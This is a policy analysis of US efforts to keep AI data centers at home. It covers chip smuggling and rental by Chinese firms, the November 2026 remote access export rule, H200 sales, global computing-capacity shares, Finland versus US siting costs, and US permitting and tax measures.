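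In the hearing, Huang said that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to inspect some of the chips at its data centers. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the law, and in his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) he said he believed it had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The testimony matters because Nvidia had a commercial interest in denying that smuggling happens. But Huang gave no number, so his testimony confirms that smuggling happens but does not help to choose between the figures of 290,000 and 1.6 million.

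The committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, treated smuggling chips and renting them as parts of the same problem. In his opening statement, he mentioned reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He did not complain about American companies building in those places.

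Whether chips go missing depends mostly on who buys them. A hyperscaler that needs its chips for its own products has little reason to sell them, and it would notice if thousands disappeared. A little-known reseller with hidden owners may have bought them to smuggle them. Smugglers also work from inside the United States. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, some of them to China.

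### Seized sites, stolen models and lost customers

A government that seized an American data center could let China use its chips. But the owner would know immediately and could erase its models remotely and stop sending software updates and spare parts. The chips would also be out of date in a few years. No government is known to have taken over an American AI data center on China's behalf. Such a seizure is much easier to imagine in a state that relies on Beijing for loans or weapons than in Finland, which belongs to the European Union and NATO.

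Stealing a model could be worth far more than stealing the chips. A frontier model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and a thief can copy its weights without the owner noticing. China would then have the model itself rather than the imitation it can get through distillation.

A data center's location has some effect on the risk that model weights will be stolen. A company that wants to run its model close to foreign customers has to keep a copy of the weights there, where foreign staff maintain the machines and foreign law applies. But *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, and many of them, such as hacking an employee's account, can be done from far away, so a data center in Texas is exposed to them too. The clearest known theft of AI secrets for China's benefit took place in California, where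 Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while working with Chinese technology firms. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026.

If the threat is meant to keep Chinese builders from winning the market, it works against that purpose, because an American company that builds only in the United States leaves its foreign customers to other builders.

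### The remote access rule

The Trump administration's own response to renting and smuggling was the remote access rule, which BIS filed on Monday 16 November 2026, four days before the news conference. It is an interim final rule, which means it applies while the public can still comment. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and comments are open until 19 January 2027.

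The rule brings renting under export law by regulating the chips, without declaring that renting is itself an export. American law already covers advanced chips based on American technology wherever they are, including those made in Taiwan and owned by a Malaysian company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send such chips to a data center abroad when the sender knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to a company based in China, or to one whose ultimate parent is based there, such as a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also covers Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo, among them Russia and Iran.

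"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, engineers multiply the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

TPP of one H100 ≈ 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s, which have a TPP of roughly 36,000 each. That is low by industry standards. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 chips with the computing speed of the H100, which would have been 2.7 times the limit. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would be about seven times the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 about 45 times.

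Operators can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centers, which are networked to work as a unit. A site that signs up a Chinese customer after its chips have arrived needs a license once it starts providing that customer with significant computing power. A site that was already doing so has 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts.

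BIS will consider each application case by case. This is more lenient than the usual policy on shipping the most powerful chips to China, which is a presumption of denial, meaning the applicant should expect a refusal. So a Chinese company has a better chance of getting permission to rent a large number of Blackwells in Malaysia than to import them.

Another part of the rule targets smuggling by requiring a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. BIS says that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and it can add others. The requirement does not apply if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is based in the United States. Instead, the exporter has to file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

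American companies are exempt only from the five-country license. Microsoft can bring chips into a data center it builds in Malaysia without that license if it uses them itself or rents them to Malaysian banks. But if it rents a thousand H100s there to Alibaba, the chips need a license, just as they would in a Malaysian company's data center.

This makes the rule hard to reconcile with Trump's threat. The exclusion gives American companies an advantage over local competitors when they build in the five countries that BIS considers riskiest, which makes sense only if American ownership lowers the chance that chips will end up in China. Trump's penalty would fall on those same American companies. On 19 November the government made it easier for Microsoft than for a Malaysian firm to fill a data center in Malaysia with chips. The next day Trump promised to tax Microsoft for building one.

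A defender could reply that the penalty is meant to keep as much capacity as possible at home, while the rule governs whatever is abroad. That is coherent, but the rule already covers the ways China has been getting access, so the penalty needs a justification other than China taking the data centers, such as jobs.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS issued it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen that before. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late in restricting chip sales to Megaspeed, a suspected smuggler. ABC News reports that on Monday, the day of the rule, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary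 Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump said he understood "both sides of it", but by Friday he was threatening American companies because of what China might take.

### What the rule might miss

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had used "for years". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a legal analysis for the industry, is more cautious about its reach, concluding that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

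Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as the main points for companies to raise in their comments. A customer might rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, for a total of 7,000, without passing the limit at any of them. Training one large model that way would be very hard because the chips have to exchange results constantly. But the customer could easily run ten smaller experiments or answer questions from users.

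The law firm also calls some of the rule's statements about past deals "contestable". The government has told companies since 2009 that cloud access was not an export, so it may have difficulty punishing those who relied on that advice. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that Congress should settle the matter by giving BIS clear power over rented computing. The House has passed such a bill, but the brief warns that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports resistance from industry groups and foreign governments, which object to Washington regulating a service that crosses so many borders.

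Enforcement depends on knowing who the customer is. The rule requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers' ownership, but front companies are designed to hide it. A developer could also move its headquarters out of China, and if it had no Chinese parent, the test would no longer cover it. Enforcing the exemption for recommendation systems would require someone to monitor how the chips are used, because the same chips can rank videos and train a language model. ChinaTalk argues that without a requirement to identify customers, the government can't know how China is getting around existing controls.

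The rule's largest omission is the United States. The rule applies to exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company's use of a chip that stays in Virginia. If Trump's penalty caused a data center to move from Finland to Virginia, its chips would no longer be subject to the strongest control his administration has on Chinese customers.

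### The chips Washington lets China buy

The United States also lets Nvidia sell some advanced chips directly to China. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for a 25% cut for the government, and BIS changed its rules the following month. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, BIS now considers applications case by case for chips with limited memory bandwidth and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. The H200's TPP is about 15,800. BIS still bars the most powerful chips, including the B200, whose TPP is well above the limit.

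Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), Nvidia's shipments of the H200 to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves the country. The Chinese buyer must also check its own customers so that it doesn't give remote access to forbidden users such as the military.

An H200 does calculations at the same speed as an H100 but has more memory, so it counts as at least one H100-equivalent. If Nvidia sold a million H200s in the United States, the cap would let it send 500,000 to China, about three-quarters of Epoch's central estimate for the total smuggled through 2025. The actual number depends on how many licenses the US government grants and whether the Chinese government lets its companies buy. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the policy gives China high-end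 chips it would not otherwise have, which helps it develop better frontier models.

Suppose a Chinese company wants 1,000 H200s. If it rents them in Malaysia, the operator needs a license under the November rule. If it buys them for a data center in Shanghai, Nvidia needs a license under the January rule. BIS decides both applications case by case, although only the sale would put the chips in China for good. A government that mainly feared China would get American computing capacity would have more reason to worry about the sale.

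The policies are easier to reconcile for newer chips. China can't legally buy Blackwells and can use them only by renting or smuggling them, so restricting rentals abroad is consistent with the sales ban.

### Finland and Malaysia

A data center that an American hyperscaler owns in Finland, like the one Google plans, differs in nearly every relevant way from a third-party site in Malaysia. The hyperscaler designs some of its own chips, uses much of the capacity for its own products and knows its large customers. The Malaysian site might belong to a regional company that has no products of its own and buys Nvidia servers to rent to anyone who pays, including Chinese developers.

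| How China could gain | US hyperscaler's site in Finland | Third-party site in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Renting | Possible if the owner accepts Chinese customers; large deals need a license | Likely, since Chinese demand is a reason to build; large deals need a license |
| Smuggling | Unlikely, because the owner needs the chips | A real risk, with a suspected route already in the trade data |
| Seizure | Very unlikely in an EU and NATO country | Unlikely, though hidden Chinese owners could control the company |
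| Theft of models | Possible, because the owner's best models may run there | A smaller prize unless an American developer rents space |

Trump chose Finland as his example, although Finland looks worse only in the row on model theft. The same models would also be worth stealing from the hyperscaler's data centers in the United States. In the other rows, the danger comes from the operator and its customers.

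Trump spoke only of penalizing American companies, so his threat would apply to the Finnish site, which an American company is building, but not to the Malaysian one. The remote access rule, by contrast, requires the Malaysian operator to get a license for any new advanced chips and another if it provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. It changes nothing for a hyperscaler in Finland that doesn't serve such customers.

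The hardest case is a site that an American company runs in Malaysia for a Chinese customer. Oracle's work for ByteDance in Southeast Asia is a real example of this kind of arrangement. Trump's penalty would at least discourage the next such project, but it would also discourage an American data center that served only Malaysian hospitals, and ByteDance could switch to an operator beyond the reach of American taxes. Under the remote access rule, BIS can refuse the license for ByteDance without affecting the hospitals.

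## Whether the location of data centers decides who leads

Trump's threat depends on the idea that the lead in AI goes to the country that houses the computers. If that idea is right, a data center in Finland may be a loss to the United States even if it gives China nothing.

A country can have a company's headquarters, its machines, or both. When an American company runs a data center in Finland, the headquarters is in the United States and the machines are in Finland. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts headquarters and operations separately. Companies based in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but operations in Switzerland account for only one. Vietnamese companies have one position, while Vietnam hosts four, including the packaging and testing of chips. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither a headquarters nor a site is enough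 to give a government control.

### How AI computing capacity is divided

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and the remaining 18% elsewhere. Its researchers traced imports through customs records and added the chips that China makes itself. The method is least reliable for smuggled chips.

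Epoch AI had used a different method for May 2025, adding up the performance of known clusters of AI chips. By that method, the United States had about three-quarters of the total and China had 15%. China's share hasn't necessarily fallen since then, because a list of known clusters and a set of customs records leave out different chips.

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *AI Chip Owners* estimates chip sales from company earnings and industry analysts, divides the chips among buyers, and repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs. Rented chips are counted under their owner, so the chips OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's. The total American share is above 71%, because the five don't include SpaceX,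 which has acquired xAI, or the cloud company CoreWeave.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data to put China's share at around 11%, measured by electric power. This measure overstates China's share because Chinese chips use more electricity per calculation. But Epoch AI's ownership figures exclude smuggled chips, which would add about three points by its central estimate.

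| What is counted | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by location, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Known clusters by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Chips by owner, latest data | at least 71% | about 11%, by electric power | at most about 18% |

The European Union has less than 5%, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

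The gap between the largest individual sites is even wider than the gap between countries. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They used satellite images to work out how much heat Horinger's cooling units could remove, which indicates how much power its computers can draw. Four buildings with dense cooling came to 286 megawatts in total. Water vapor above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans were among the signs that three of the four were running.

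Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that Horinger held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 76% of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, so the total equals about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power. Only two other Chinese sites seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus until at least 2028.

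At Horinger, Huawei is short of chips more than buildings or electricity. In December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. Each chip of that generation does the work of about 2.5 H100s. With chips that efficient, Horinger's 286 megawatts could support the equivalent of about 357,000 H100s, roughly three times what Huawei will have there once the fourth building opens. China can already build and power large facilities, so another building in Europe would be of little use to it without chips.

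China has a tenth of the world's computing capacity, yet its best models are only months behind America's. This suggests that housing the most computers doesn't by itself determine who leads. The difference in capacity may matter more for running AI for large numbers of users, or later, if AI takes over much of AI research and progress depends on how many copies a lab can run.

### How much American capacity is abroad

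No one has published what share of the hyperscalers' capacity is outside the United States. Epoch AI tracks who owns the chips but not where they are, though it says building abroad is "fairly common" for these companies.

Its two sets of figures do put an upper limit on the share of the five hyperscalers' capacity that is abroad. The hyperscalers own 71% of the world's capacity and have very little in China. About 18% of the world's capacity is outside both the United States and China. If the hyperscalers owned all of that 18%, about a quarter of their capacity (18 ÷ 71) would be abroad. The real share must be smaller, because European, Gulf and Asian companies own some of the chips in those countries. The limit is rough because the location data run into 2026 and the ownership data stop at the end of 2025.

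Probably only a small part of the capacity abroad trains frontier models. In May 2026 Epoch AI concluded that most of the world's AI computing capacity was not going to the frontier labs. Epoch doesn't know whether the hyperscalers use more of their chips for cloud customers, their own AI labs, or products such as search and advertising. The labs also use some of their chips to answer users' questions rather than to train models.

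Many foreign sites are also too small for frontier training. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a 100-megawatt data center as large but no longer big enough. A few projects abroad would be, notably OpenAI's Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates. If Trump is worried that superintelligence will be trained in another country, he could limit his penalty to sites big enough for frontier training.

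### Why companies build abroad

Latency, data laws and reliability, the reasons that Bragg's article gives for building abroad, don't apply equally to every kind of work.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Helsinki is roughly 7,000 kilometers from the data centers of northern Virginia, so a message and its reply take at least 70 milliseconds, and in practice more like 100 because cables don't run straight. This delay isn't a problem for training, and someone waiting several seconds for a written answer won't notice it. But it is awkward in a spoken conversation, and it adds up when an AI agent works in small steps. If software in Helsinki calls a model in Virginia 300 times in a row, the distance adds about half a minute.

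Some laws require companies to store data locally. India's central bank has required payment companies to store their payment data in India since 2018. The European Union lets companies send personal data to the United States, but its highest court struck down the legal arrangement for these transfers in 2015 and its replacement in 2020. A company with servers in Europe can keep operating if the court strikes down the current arrangement too.

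To be reliable, a service needs somewhere else to run when a fire or power failure shuts down a data center. For customers whose data must stay in Europe, the backup has to be in Europe too, so one data center there often leads to a second.

Electricity, especially how soon a company can get it, is now the main reason for choosing where to build large AI sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. In the United States, such a site is worth about $10 billion over its life. Opening a year late reduces that value by about $550 million, while doubling the price of electricity reduces it by about $441 million. A full data center of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at first, so a company will pay a lot to start sooner.

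Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that getting from project approval to running chips takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The United States ranks second overall, after the Emirates, with Finland and Canada close behind because both have cheap power and cool climates. If American projects took a year longer, the country would fall to fifth, behind Finland. The researchers have more confidence in the general pattern than in the dollar figures, which depend on many assumptions about costs that companies keep private.

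The American figure of 24 months leaves out early planning and land permits, and Trump blamed permits in September when he complained that Google was going to Finland. A company that expects to spend an extra year getting permission at home has a good financial reason to prefer Finland, whatever it thinks about China.

### Google's plans in Finland

Google said in September 2026 that it would invest €13 billion in Finland across four data center sites, Stan reports. The plan involves both nuclear and wind power. Google has run a data center in a former paper mill in Hamina, on the Finnish coast, since 2011, and cools it with seawater.

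Trump named no company on 20 November, so linking his remark to Google is an inference. The Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat reported the remark that evening. Its report, which Cedar News republished as *Trump ei halua yritysten rakentavan datakeskuksia ulkomaille, mainitsi myös Suomen* (2026), doesn't mention Google and includes no comment from the Finnish government.

### What happens to a barred site

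Suppose an American hyperscaler plans a 500-megawatt AI data center in Finland, and Trump blocks it. At the Abilene ratio of 2 kilowatts per chip, the site would hold 250,000 chips, equivalent to about 625,000 H100s.

The world had 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The five hyperscalers' 71% share is about 12.1 million. With everything else held constant, adding the site changes the totals as follows.

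| What happens to the site | Hyperscalers' capacity | Their share of the world's | Capacity added in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in Finland as planned | 12.8 million | 72.0% | none |
| Built in the US on time | 12.8 million | 72.0% | 625,000 |
| Built in the US a year late | 12.1 million for a year, then 12.8 million | 71.0%, then 72.0% | 625,000 after a year |
| Built in Finland by a foreign company | 12.1 million | 68.5% | none |
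| Never built | 12.1 million | 71.0% | none |

American companies never end up with more capacity than they would have had without the ban. In the best outcome for Trump, the company builds in the United States on time, which moves 625,000 H100-equivalents to the country but does not change how much capacity American companies own.

If the Carnegie estimate for 100 megawatts can be multiplied by five, a year's delay would cost the company about $2.75 billion. A tax would have to be roughly that large to change its decision. If building in the United States meant opening a year later, the company would rather pay a $2 billion tax and build in Finland. At $4 billion, it might build in the United States instead, or it might drop the project.

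The ban harms American ownership most if a foreign company takes over the site. The Americans would lose 625,000 H100-equivalents and their competitors would gain as many, so the difference between them would change by 1.25 million. The new owner would probably still buy American-designed chips, so Americans would keep some of the money and some legal control.

The table treats the chips as tied to the site, but they may not be. If chips are scarcer than data center space with the electricity to run them, the company will install the 250,000 chips in its other data centers, and a ban on one site will hardly affect its total. If electricity is scarcer, the company will have to wait or buy fewer chips. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now", which suggests that at least part of the loss would be real.

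One site's share of the world's computing capacity also shrinks quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total grew at that pace for two years, it would pass 100 million H100-equivalents, and the share held by a site with 625,000 would fall from 3.7% to 0.6%. A general ban would be much more serious, because the hyperscalers may be placing as much as a quarter of their new capacity abroad.

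### The chipmaking precedent

Trump expected lasting damage because, he said, letting chipmaking move abroad had been "very destructive". The American share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity did fall, from 37% in 1990 to about 12% in 2020, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's trade group. Stanford HAI notes that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, now makes almost every leading AI chip.

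Chip factories are very hard to get back once a country loses them. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps, and engineers spend years learning how to produce enough chips without defects. They learn most of this in a working factory, where making one generation of chips prepares them to make the next. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, after delays that it blamed partly on a shortage of skilled workers. It flew in experienced staff from Taiwan.

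| | Advanced chip factory | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Engineers who learn over many years in working factories | Construction crews and electricians, then a fairly small staff |
| Suppliers | A few makers of highly specialized machines and materials | Chipmakers, mostly in Taiwan, and makers of power and cooling equipment |
| Equipment life | Often decades | Three to six years for chips and servers |
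| Rebuilding | More than four years for TSMC in Arizona, with help from Taiwan | About two years in the United States |

A data center is easier to replace because its equipment has a short life. Its owner has to buy new chips every three to six years wherever the building is, and can put the next set in Ohio instead of Finland. A company that leaves a data center behind loses a building, a power connection and some aging chips. The company's know-how is mostly in the design of its chips, networks and software, and Google does much of that work in California.

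Ownership is a second problem with the precedent. American chip companies handed much of their manufacturing to foreign companies that became better at it than they were. They could have built abroad without doing so. Intel has made chips in Ireland since the 1990s, and its factories there remained part of its own manufacturing. A Google data center in Finland is more like Intel's Irish factories than like TSMC. If Trump keeps American companies out of Finland and a foreign company builds there instead, the result will be closer to the loss he regrets.

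Reliance on foreign suppliers is a better reason for concern, but moving data centers to the United States wouldn't solve that problem. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that American chip factories get more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed for chipmaking. A data center in Virginia needs the same Taiwanese chips as one in Finland, and a war over Taiwan would cut off new chips for both.

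Trump's comparison does hold for construction. Crews who build one large data center after another get faster at it, and the makers of transformers and cooling systems tend to set up near steady customers. If most of the work moved abroad for a decade, the United States could lose some of its ability to build them. There is no sign of this yet, with 72% of the world's data center capacity in the country.

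### Whether the United States is ten years ahead in chips

Trump claimed a ten-year lead over China in chipmaking. He also credited Nvidia's Jensen Huang with putting the country "literally 10 years advanced over other companies", as Rainey quotes him.

The performance of individual chips suggests a shorter lead. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which fills most of Horinger, went into large-scale use in 2025. It has about three-quarters of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, but is faster than the H100's 2020 predecessor. Huawei was therefore about three to five years behind.

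The gap in total output is larger, because Huawei also makes far fewer chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips by the performance of each and find that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing capacity than Nvidia. To turn this into years, suppose Nvidia's output has doubled every nine months, like that of the whole market. Reaching 25 times the original output takes about 4.6 doublings:

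4.6 × 9 months ≈ 42 months, or 3.5 years

A ten-year lead at the same pace would mean that Nvidia was producing nearly 10,000 times as much as Huawei.

Huawei could still fall further behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could drop to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get memory chips from abroad. The number of years China is behind also doesn't show how long it will take to catch up, because export controls deny it some of the equipment that Nvidia's suppliers used.

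A ten-year lead over China is most believable for the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls have kept them out of China. Chipmakers began using them for mass production in 2019, so a Chinese machine ready for mass production in 2029 would be ten years behind. But that lead belongs to ASML and its customers, chiefly in Taiwan and South Korea, as much as to the United States.

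The claim is wrong about "other companies" in general. Google's latest AI chip, the TPUv7, has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100, close to the Nvidia B200's 2.5 times.

### What a host country can do

The location of a data center matters most when governments stop respecting ownership. In ordinary times, Google can decide who uses its computers in Finland, and Google is subject to American law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American investigators require an American company to hand over data that it stores abroad. But Finnish police, unlike American police, can enter the building. A Finnish court can order the power turned off, and the European Union can set conditions on what runs there.

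Governments sometimes take control of foreign-owned property. After Western sanctions in 2022, Russian airlines kept about 400 planes leased from foreign companies, and the owners could do little except sue and claim on their insurance. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company based in the Netherlands, because it feared that production and knowledge would move abroad. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's factory in China. Dutch authority over the headquarters didn't get those chips out of China, and carmakers in several countries soon ran short.

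The Dutch case is the stronger evidence that a data center in a friendly country is not completely safe, because a democratic member of the EU and NATO used its own law to override a foreign owner. However, that owner was a Chinese company, and the Dutch government suspended the order within two months.

In an emergency, the United States might also want to take over computers for its own use. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders first. Using it on a data center in Texas would be fairly simple, but if the computers were in Finland, the Finnish government could object and might want them for its own defense.

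Overseas data centers may also be physically attacked. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that they may become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe this danger in the Persian Gulf, where the Iranian military has publicly threatened OpenAI's site in the Emirates. By one estimate, war insurance there rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a long war that delayed construction by a year would drop the Emirates from first place to sixth.

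Finland is much safer, but it has a long border with Russia and depends on cables under the Baltic Sea. Two of them, a data cable to Germany and a power cable to Estonia, were cut within six weeks of each other in late 2024. Damage like that could interrupt a data center's service without letting anyone else use its chips.

These risks are a good argument for keeping the most important training runs at home, along with enough capacity for an emergency. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept much of the argument and believe that the countries hosting the data centers will shape who controls AI. But they want the United States to build with its democratic allies, because they doubt that it can house everything itself. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, worries that undemocratic countries with plenty of energy and few regulations could overtake the United States in computing, but it also warns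 that a heavily protectionist policy would have drawbacks. Neither concern is a reason to penalize a data center in a democratic ally such as Finland.

The United States would keep its lead in AI computing capacity even if it lost the use of every AI chip abroad tomorrow. It would still have 72% of the world's capacity, about seven times as much as China. If China somehow took all the chips in every country except the United States, as Trump fears, it would have 28%. Europe 2031 forecasts that by 2031 China will have about 15%, Europe 5% and the rest of the world 11%, which would leave the United States with 69%.

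## The administration's push to build AI in the United States

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump announced a data center company called Stargate. "We want to keep it in this country," he said of AI, according to the transcript in The American Presidency Project's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025). "China is a competitor, and others are competitors." He made the same two points together in November 2026, when he threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad.

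Between those two dates, his administration tried to bring data centers and chip factories to the United States with permits, tax breaks, tariffs and deals. Most of these measures made it cheaper or easier to build at home, while the November threat would make it more expensive to build abroad.

### Stargate

Stargate's founders were OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi state investment firm MGX. They planned to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said they would start with $100 billion and aim to reach the full sum within four years.

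Trump said that this money "normally would have gone to China or other countries", and China in particular. This resembles his later claim that China would take the data centers, and suggests that he was already thinking about lost business. But his earlier statement is hard to believe of Stargate. OpenAI could not have built the same data centers in China, because American export controls had kept Nvidia's best chips out of the country since 2022.

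Trump talked about jobs, electricity and the size of the buildings, while Son brought up superintelligence, in the older technical sense. Son expected machines to match people "very, very soon" and artificial superintelligence to follow.

Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were already under construction in Abilene, Texas. Work there began before Trump took office, so his policies can't have prompted it, though Son said the partners would not have gone ahead with Stargate if Trump had lost. In September 2025 the companies named five more American sites, which brought their plans to nearly 7 gigawatts. That December, Abilene was running on a little over 200 megawatts, about 3% of the planned total.

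Trump said he would use emergency declarations to let Stargate build power plants beside its data centers. He did not offer the company public money.

### Permits and federal land

Trump had declared a national energy emergency the day before, which let agencies use faster procedures for power plants and pipelines. In July 2025 he signed an executive order for data centers. It directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews and offer federal land for projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or cost at least $500 million. That month the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. In his last week as president, Joe Biden had also ordered agencies to lease land to AI developers, so the idea has had support in both parties.

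An executive order can't change the laws that require the reviews. Congress changed them with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, federal agencies must study a project's likely effects and hear from the public before approving it. This process often takes five years or more, according to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). The new act tightens the deadlines, exempts projects with little federal involvement and generally gives opponents 150 days to sue.

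Most of the act deals with power lines, pipelines and power plants, but the Fortune article *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) calls it "very much a data center bill" because a lack of power is the biggest obstacle to new AI sites. The act is also meant to make data center developers pay for their own electricity.

The bill moved quickly after the midterms. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, with 14 Democrats in favor (Henderson, 2026, *Senate Passes Permitting Bill 62 to 33, Heads to the House*). At his news conference the next day, Trump said it would "cause tremendous amounts of new building", Daly and Cooper report. The House approved it 249 to 176 on 1 December, with 46 Democrats in favor. Republican leaders wanted to finish before Democrats take control of Congress in January.

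The administration expects the act to bring in $1.5 trillion of energy investment (Portuondo, 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*). The act is too new to have produced any buildings. Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, called it "the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history", and other opponents objected that tribes and local communities would have less say. The act mainly concerns federal approvals, but for a data center on private land, the harder approval is often the zoning vote of a town or county. The act offers local governments technical advice on data centers through a new assistance program.

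Faster permits address the reason Trump gave for Google's interest in Finland. In the Carnegie Endowment's financial model, a year's delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt data center about $550 million. If permitting reform cut a year from the American schedule, it would do as much to attract such a project as a $550 million tax on the Finnish alternative, at no cost to the company.

### Tax write-offs

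The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that this would cost the government about $363 billion over ten years, across all industries. Equipment used mainly outside the United States doesn't qualify.

Suppose an American company buys $10 billion of servers and pays the federal corporate tax rate of 21%. If it installs them in Ohio, it saves $2.1 billion of tax in the first year. If it installs them in Finland and owns them directly, it must spread the deduction over about six tax years:

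First year: 10% of the cost, saving $210 million  
Next four years: 20% each, saving $420 million a year  
Sixth year: 10%, saving $210 million

The total is the same, but money that arrives later is worth less. At an interest rate of 8%, the Finnish deductions are worth about $1.74 billion today, so Ohio has an advantage of roughly $360 million. In practice, a foreign subsidiary often owns the foreign servers, in which case the host country's tax rules also matter.

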